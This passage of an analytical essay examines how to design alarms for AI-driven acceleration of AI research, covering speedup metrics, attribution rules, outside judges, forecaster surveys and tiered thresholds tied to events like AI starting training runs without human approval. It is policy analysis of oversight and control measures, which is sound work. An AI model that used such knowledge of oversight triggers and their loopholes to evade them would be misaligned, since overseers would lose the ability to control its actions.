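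Anthropic proposed three measurements of its own in September 2026: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company allocates compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the first reading of the share of research that AI leads. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may be close to full automation by the end of that year.

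A share of this kind has a big advantage over a multiplier because it describes work that actually happened, so nobody has to estimate how fast the company would have worked without AI. It would still need a fixed rule for deciding who led a piece of work, and a company could raise the share without going any faster by giving AI its easiest projects.

To use an early sign as a trigger, a company also has to know what the sign leads to. Greenblatt's formula implies that doubling overall progress takes a labor uplift of about 5.3, while Anthropic's estimate in the spring implied about 40. A company could measure labor uplift perfectly and still not know whether an uplift of 6 meant it had already doubled its pace or was still far from doing so. Labor uplift therefore works better as a trigger for gathering evidence than as a substitute for the doubling.

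Anthropic's policy allows acting on an expected doubling, which removes the lag but relies on forecasts that outsiders so far can't check.

### Agreeing on the measurement

People don't yet agree on what to measure, and noise and lag would remain even if they did. The policy has to specify a baseline, an estimator (the method for calculating the speedup) and a rule for attribution. If the company leaves any of these open, it can see the results first and then choose the option that gives the more convenient answer.

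The choice of estimator can determine whether the alarm is triggered. METR's result for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, a wider range than the statistical interval. The low end is well below an alarm point of 2, and the high end is well above it. A written rule could specify the tests, the type of trend line, and whether unreleased models count. Because tests stop being useful over time, it should also describe how to replace them, for instance by running old and new tests side by side for six months and having an outside statistician approve the change.

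A rule for attributing a speedup to AI is harder to set in advance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. That is a speedup of 1.9, the same figure METR later found at Anthropic, but AI contributed little to the 2024 speedup. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by only 40 percent that year. Without an attribution rule, an alarm set at 1.5 would have gone off falsely if it tracked the ECI score, and would not have gone off if it tracked the time horizon.

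But if the alarm waits until everyone agrees that AI caused the speedup, it may never go off. METR and Tadepalli disagree even though they accept the same doubling. The best remedy is to decide beforehand who has to prove what. A policy could treat any large acceleration as the work of AI unless the company shows otherwise. This would produce some false alarms, as it would have in 2024, but the company, unlike outsiders, has the data to correct them. Anthropic requires only that AI's role be "plausible," which is a step in this direction.

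METR avoided the attribution problem in a pilot forecasting study that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute soon after the release of GPT-5. The study defined a "3X acceleration" as effective compute growing at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth from any source counts, including larger budgets, so nobody has to work out what AI contributed. If effective compute grew 35-fold a year in the earlier period, as Anthropic once estimated, tripling that pace means growth of 35 × 35 × 35, or about 43,000-fold, in a single year.

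Models that far apart have no benchmark in common, because any test hard enough for the stronger model would be too hard for the weaker one. METR's definition therefore relies on a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. They would ask how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model, if a team had about three months to adapt those methods to the extra compute. METR did not use text prediction as the measure because it misses gains from later stages of training.

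The definition suits a forecasting question better than an alarm. A panel can handle cases that a formula didn't foresee, but different panels may reach different answers. Even with METR's careful wording, some forecasters seem to have interpreted the concepts differently. The two-year window also makes the definition slow to register a speedup. In the example where the multiplier doubles every six months, the true value passes 3 in month 10, but the two-year average doesn't reach 3 until month 19, when the true multiplier is 8.7.

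### Who decides

In early November 2026, only Anthropic had the authority to apply the rule and decide whether it had crossed its threshold, though METR and Cotra each published a view. Anthropic also had the most to lose from an early alarm.

An outside judge would fix this only with enough access. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the share of research that AI performs. But this monitoring role would not by itself give them the authority to declare that a measurement had crossed a threshold.

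Commercial secrets are less of an obstacle than they seem, because common knowledge requires a public verdict but not public evidence. METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic despite the redactions. A judge could likewise announce each quarter its estimate of the probability that the company has passed its alarm point, and keep the supporting data confidential. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive metrics privately to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

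Readers would then have to trust the judge. Several judges working separately would be better than one, because a company that disliked a verdict couldn't dismiss it as one organization's opinion. One company's acceleration could go unnoticed in industry totals.

### Agreement on the speed and disagreement on the danger

METR's pilot also shows what an acceleration alarm could fail to settle. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI took part, along with ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events in general. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, first without any conditions and then on the assumption that AI systems could do better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month:

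| Group | Chance of a 3X acceleration | Chance if AI does better at month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

These are medians from a small group, and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Both groups would probably give higher figures now that METR has found a doubling at one company. The comparison between the columns is more useful than the numbers. Success at month-long projects brought the two groups close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their minds. Beating people at day-long research tasks would have given both groups little new information, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

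The groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. METR asked about events such as a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid. The experts' median estimate was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Some superforecasters didn't, and many doubted that AGI would quickly change energy use, given physical limits and human intervention.

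Everyone could therefore accept an alarm as genuine and still be as divided as before about whether to worry. In a smoke-filled building, people already agree that fire is dangerous, so the alarm only has to make it acceptable to leave. For AI research, people also have to agree on the response beforehand, because those who think fast progress is harmless won't change their minds over a reading of 2 or 3.

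### One number, several steps, or a number and an event

The simplest design has one alarm point, such as 2, and one set of actions. It is easy to remember and to write into a contract or a law. But the decision to act depends on a single noisy comparison, so the company has a strong incentive to dispute the estimate at 1.9 and again at 2.1. A single point is also likely to come too late for slow precautions and too early for drastic ones.

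A staircase replaces the single point with several, each with a stronger response. A made-up version could look like this, with the time to the next step at two different speeds:

| Multiplier | Response | If it doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Outside evaluators receive internal data | 1.6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | The company completes its security and monitoring | 2.5 months | 10 months |
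| 2 | The next large training run waits for outside approval | 3.5 months | 14 months |
| 3 | Development stops until the company proves it has contained the risk | | |

A comparison from Yudkowsky supports this design. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would arrive in thirty years, anyone who proposed to do nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when. Without one, they would just be procrastinating. The lower steps also serve as the drills his reader had in mind. A company that has opened its records at 1.25 has practiced obeying the rule, and outsiders have seen it do so.

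A series of alarms set at increasing rates is less clear than a single alarm. There is no one point at which everyone learns that the situation has changed, and people may get used to small warnings. If the rate rises fast, the second alarm goes off before the company has finished responding to the first. If the rate is a twelve-month average, several alarms could go off in the same report.

The remaining design pairs the number with an event such as full automation, and the alarm can require both or just one. If it requires both a doubling and full automation, it will miss any large acceleration that happens while people still do part of the work. METR found that gap in Anthropic's February risk report. If either is enough, as in Anthropic's current threshold, the event can trigger the alarm when the number does not.

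The difference shows up in four situations:

| What happens | One number | Staircase | Number or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help makes research accelerate rapidly | Goes off late | First steps go off earlier | Goes off late, unless the event comes first |
| AI does all the research, but a shortage of chips holds the pace to 1.6 | Silent | Only the lower steps go off | Goes off |
| AI's help grows but only offsets harder research | Silent | Silent | Goes off if AI reaches full automation |
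| The company doubles its pace by buying chips | False alarm without an attribution rule | Several false alarms | False alarm without an attribution rule |

The third row assumes that the baseline is the company's past pace. The number would rise if the baseline were instead the company's pace without AI, but the alarm would then depend on a pace that nobody can observe. None of the designs detects the critical point directly, because feedback can become self-sustaining at almost any value of the multiplier and long before full automation.

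Full automation is also hard to define, because a company could keep a few people to approve experiments and truthfully say that AI doesn't do all the work. Chan and colleagues propose, as one of their metrics, that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do with and without human approval. A better trigger would be the first time a company lets AI start a large training run without a person's approval, because the company would have to change its list and an auditor could check the date. The company could avoid this trigger by keeping an employee who approves everything without reading it, so the auditor would also need to check how long approvals take and how often the employee says no.
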